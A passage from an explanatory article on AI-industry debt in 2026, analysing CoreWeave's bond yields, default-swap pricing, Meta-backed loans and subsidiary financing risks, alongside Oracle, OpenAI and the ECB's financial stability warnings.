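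Short contracts can be safer than their length suggests, because they pay more per year. CoreWeave charges over $40 million a year per megawatt for its shorter contracts, compared with $20–25 million for those of four or five years. At $40 million a year, a three-year contract would bring in $120 million per megawatt, about as much as a five-year contract at $25 million a year. The lenders could then do well even if the chips rented for very little afterwards. The risk is larger for CoreWeave's data-centre leases, which reportedly run for 12 to 15 years.

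Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 covers part of the gap. The deal's original value of $6.3 billion would cover less than two years of CoreWeave's interest at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia also owned almost 13% of CoreWeave in August, according to Fortune (2026), so it would lose both an investment and a customer if CoreWeave failed. That gives Nvidia a reason to help, although a general slump would weaken Nvidia too.

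### Why CoreWeave pays both 7% and 18%

In June 2026 lenders were still easing their terms. Applied Digital, which was building a data centre for CoreWeave in North Dakota, sold bonds at a yield of 7%, down from 10% for the same project six months earlier. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, took this as a sign that investors now saw less risk in AI data centres.

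A bond's yield is the return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays it, so the yield rises when the price falls. The table combines figures for several different bonds, taken from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), Ehsan's *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (2026) and Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave* (2026).

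| Date in 2026 | Debt | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| June | CoreWeave bonds sold that month | 9.675% |
| Mid-October | The same bonds | about 15% |
| 25 November | CoreWeave's 9% bonds due 2031 | 18% |
| 25 November | CoreWeave's 9.75% bonds due 2031 | 17.9% |
| November | Meta's new five-year bonds | 5.85% |
| Late November | Planned CoreWeave loan backed by a Meta contract | 7–7.5% |

Investors can also insure against a default by buying a credit default swap, which pays out if the borrower fails. In late November five years of insurance on CoreWeave cost a record 13.14% of the insured amount per year. If *s* is this cost and bondholders would recover a share *R* of their money after a default, the chance of default within five years is roughly:

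$$P=1-e^{-5s/(1-R)}=1-e^{-5\times0.1314/0.6}\approx67\%$$

The calculation assumes, as is common, that bondholders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default. Ehsan cites a similar chance of default, 68%. Such estimates overstate the chance that investors expect, because sellers of default insurance also charge for taking the risk. If that charge made up half the price, the chance would be about 42%, which is still very high.

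CoreWeave nevertheless got its loan, setting terms in early December on about $4.3 billion for six years to buy Nvidia chips for Meta's use in Georgia. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports that investors offered over $8 billion. The loan has an investment-grade rating, although CoreWeave itself is rated junk, meaning that rating agencies consider its debt risky.

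Ehsan explains that both rates can be right. Holders of the ordinary bonds have no claim on particular assets. The lenders on the new loan have first claim on the chips and on what Meta pays for them, and are repaid in instalments.

Security alone does not explain the low rate. Chips also secure one of CoreWeave's older loans, yet the junk-rated part of that loan costs 13 percentage points more than the benchmark rate, while the new loan costs 3 points more. CoreWeave was a younger company when it arranged the older loan, but the difference suggests that lenders care more about the customer than about the chips. The new loan's rate is only 1.15 to 1.65 points above Meta's own, and more than 10 points below CoreWeave's.

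CoreWeave paid a higher rate in December than in March, even on a loan tied to Meta. In March, it borrowed $8.5 billion at 2.25 points above the benchmark. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reports that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed that loan. The extra 0.75 points in December cost about $33 million a year on the new loan. CoreWeave can easily afford that, but the increase means lenders had become more cautious about the safest deals too.

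Under the Meta agreement that CoreWeave has published, Meta pays only for computing power it receives. If CoreWeave finishes the data centre late or runs it badly, Meta may owe less or get advance payments back. Unless the new contract makes Meta pay regardless, the lenders have taken on some of CoreWeave's risk at an interest rate close to Meta's.

### How one contract could bring down the rest of CoreWeave

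CoreWeave borrows for each group of customer contracts through a separate subsidiary. Each subsidiary pays its lenders first and passes what is left to the parent company. The parent has to pay its suppliers, the interest on its own bonds and the part of each project that the loans do not cover.

This arrangement protects the lenders to one project from trouble at another, but it leaves the parent exposed to all of them. Under four of its loans, if CoreWeave breaks a contract so badly that the customer may cancel it, the lenders can stop cash from that project reaching the parent. The parent also guarantees most of its subsidiaries' loans, but not the two that rely on Meta, so it might have to support the failing project with less cash than before and miss a bond payment while its other customers were still paying on time.

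Cheap loans to subsidiaries do not remove this danger. Between January and September 2026 CoreWeave added $25.9 billion of debt after repayments, of which the parent raised $14.5 billion by selling bonds and convertible notes. In November its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent did not intend to sell more unsecured debt through 2027 "at current yields". CoreWeave has therefore given up, for now, the source of more than half of that added debt.

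CoreWeave plans to replace that money with loans to subsidiaries, credit from suppliers, and payments from customers. It says loans to its subsidiaries can cover 70–100% of a project. On planned capital expenditure of about $38 billion for 2026, borrowing 90% would leave $3.8 billion to find elsewhere, and borrowing 70% would leave $11.4 billion. The share of a project that lenders will finance therefore matters at least as much to CoreWeave as the interest rate.

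### Oracle, OpenAI and Meta

AI borrowers also compete for the same lenders. EconoTimes cites an estimate by *The Economist* that companies in the AI supply chain, including power utilities, had borrowed nearly $850 billion in 2026 by mid-October. Their combined debt was over $3 trillion. This many new bonds can push bond prices down even if nobody doubts the borrowers, because investors want a higher return for putting more of their money into one industry.

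The bond investor Pimco had bought about $18 billion of debt for Meta's Hyperion campus and $10 billion for an Oracle data centre. By late October it had sold about half of each, according to Schmedders. Pimco made a profit, so these were not forced sales, but they left other investors with more AI debt to absorb.

OpenAI met the same reluctance from shareholders. It had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by 30 October it had cut the target to about $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion because AI shares were falling and some investors had reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). OpenAI expects to need an average of $56 billion a year in outside funding until 2030, so the missing $10 billion would have covered only about two months. The shortfall matters more as a sign of how investors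 might respond when it next seeks money.

OpenAI rents computing power from both Oracle and CoreWeave, so one disappointing OpenAI funding round can make lenders and other investors doubt the income of several borrowers at once.

Oracle tried to settle such doubts on 20 November by stating that it had "secured all the funding we need to fulfill our contract with OpenAI". It had just raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares, according to *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). If this is right, Oracle can finish building without borrowing more, so its projects won't be left half-built for lack of money. But OpenAI may still be unable to pay the rent, and Oracle needs that rent on time because it expects to spend more cash than it earns until about the end of 2027.

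Oracle is also a tenant. In September it warned the developer of its Jupiter campus in New Mexico that it might defer payments if the campus was not ready in 2028. Investors later quoted prices of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar for $18 billion of loans tied to the site, a paper loss of about a tenth for the lenders. Oracle said such notices did not by themselves mean a project was late.

A change at one tenant can affect separate projects immediately. For example, S&P extended its negative outlook on Meta to the vehicles that financed Hyperion and the El Paso campus. A negative outlook means that S&P might lower the rating later.

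### What did the European Central Bank warn about?

The European Central Bank's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, says in its foreword that AI companies keep adding debt and that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". It also says that their share prices depend on very ambitious profit forecasts.

Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank (ECB) as warning that a change in what investors believe about AI "could trigger an abrupt market repricing". European investors are directly exposed because American technology companies now sell bonds in euros. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) lists financing problems and competition from cheaper models among the possible causes of a change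 in investors' beliefs. The ECB therefore sees the lack of a moat as a risk to lenders as well as shareholders.

EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that Europe's banks were well placed to absorb losses, but that some investment funds and other non-bank companies were more vulnerable. The rules that protect the financial system are also less developed for them.

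The only official estimate of possible losses is fairly reassuring. The Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system* reports that the European Central Bank simulated a severe global shock to private credit and found "limited" direct losses for euro-area financial institutions. But direct losses are only the start of a leverage cycle, and institutions that lose little on their own loans could still be hurt if other investors had to sell shares and bonds that those institutions also own. The bank also warned that the risk would grow if private lending to AI companies kept rising quickly.

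### Why the damage may stay contained

The most important tenants have plenty of cash, and some of them now finance their suppliers. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits between November and February. Unlike with a loan, CoreWeave does not have to repay an advance in cash if it delivers the computing power. But OpenAI's agreement lets it cancel an order and recover unused advances if events outside CoreWeave's control delay delivery by 30 days, and Meta has a similar right. CoreWeave may have spent the money on construction by then, so these advances are least dependable when a project runs late.

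Lenders are better protected when capacity is scarce. CoreWeave said in August that it had sold out its capacity, so it could probably replace a customer that left. The shortage also counteracts the feedback loop, because existing data centres face less competition when developers delay or cancel new ones. This effect disappears if demand for AI falls.

Companies can also still sell shares. Anthropic's offering in November raised far more than CoreWeave or OpenAI were seeking. On 7 December CoreWeave announced a $3 billion share sale to Jane Street, a trading firm that is also one of its customers. Jane Street paid $60 for a share that had last sold for $47.94, but also received the right to buy another at $95 until 2031. *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values that right at $18–32, so Jane Street effectively paid $28–42 for the share itself. CoreWeave never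 has to repay the cash, but the sale was expensive for existing shareholders despite the $60 price.

### Have borrowers missed any payments?

When a CoreWeave bond falls to 76.6 cents on the dollar, an investor who sells it loses money, but CoreWeave still owes the same interest and can keep operating. A missed payment, however, can let lenders seize assets and may put other loans that the company has guaranteed into default. The table separates the stages of the feedback loop.

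| Stage | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Higher borrowing costs | Yes, large for CoreWeave and small for its Meta-backed loans |
| Delayed projects | Oracle warned of a possible delay in New Mexico but did not confirm one |
| Fewer orders | Not yet: the four biggest spenders and CoreWeave were still spending heavily |
| Less valuable collateral | Prices of some loans and bonds fell, but chip rents rose |
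| Demands for more security | CoreWeave had turned to secured loans, though lenders still financed over 90% of its Meta project |
| Missed payments | CoreWeave reported that it was meeting its loan conditions |

The loop had therefore started but not finished. Lenders had mostly moved their money from weak companies to strong ones, as careful lenders should. That shift can leave a weak company short of money even while its industry is still growing.

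CoreWeave faces a harder test in 2027, because the repayments due that year rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion during the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43–62% of this is outside the loans that customer contracts repay, so the parent company would have to find roughly $4.7–6.8 billion. If it had to borrow $5 billion at 18%, the interest would be $900 million a year, more than four times its operating income in the third quarter. With the advance payments and the cash from its share sale, it may avoid borrowing at that rate if it finishes its data centres on time.
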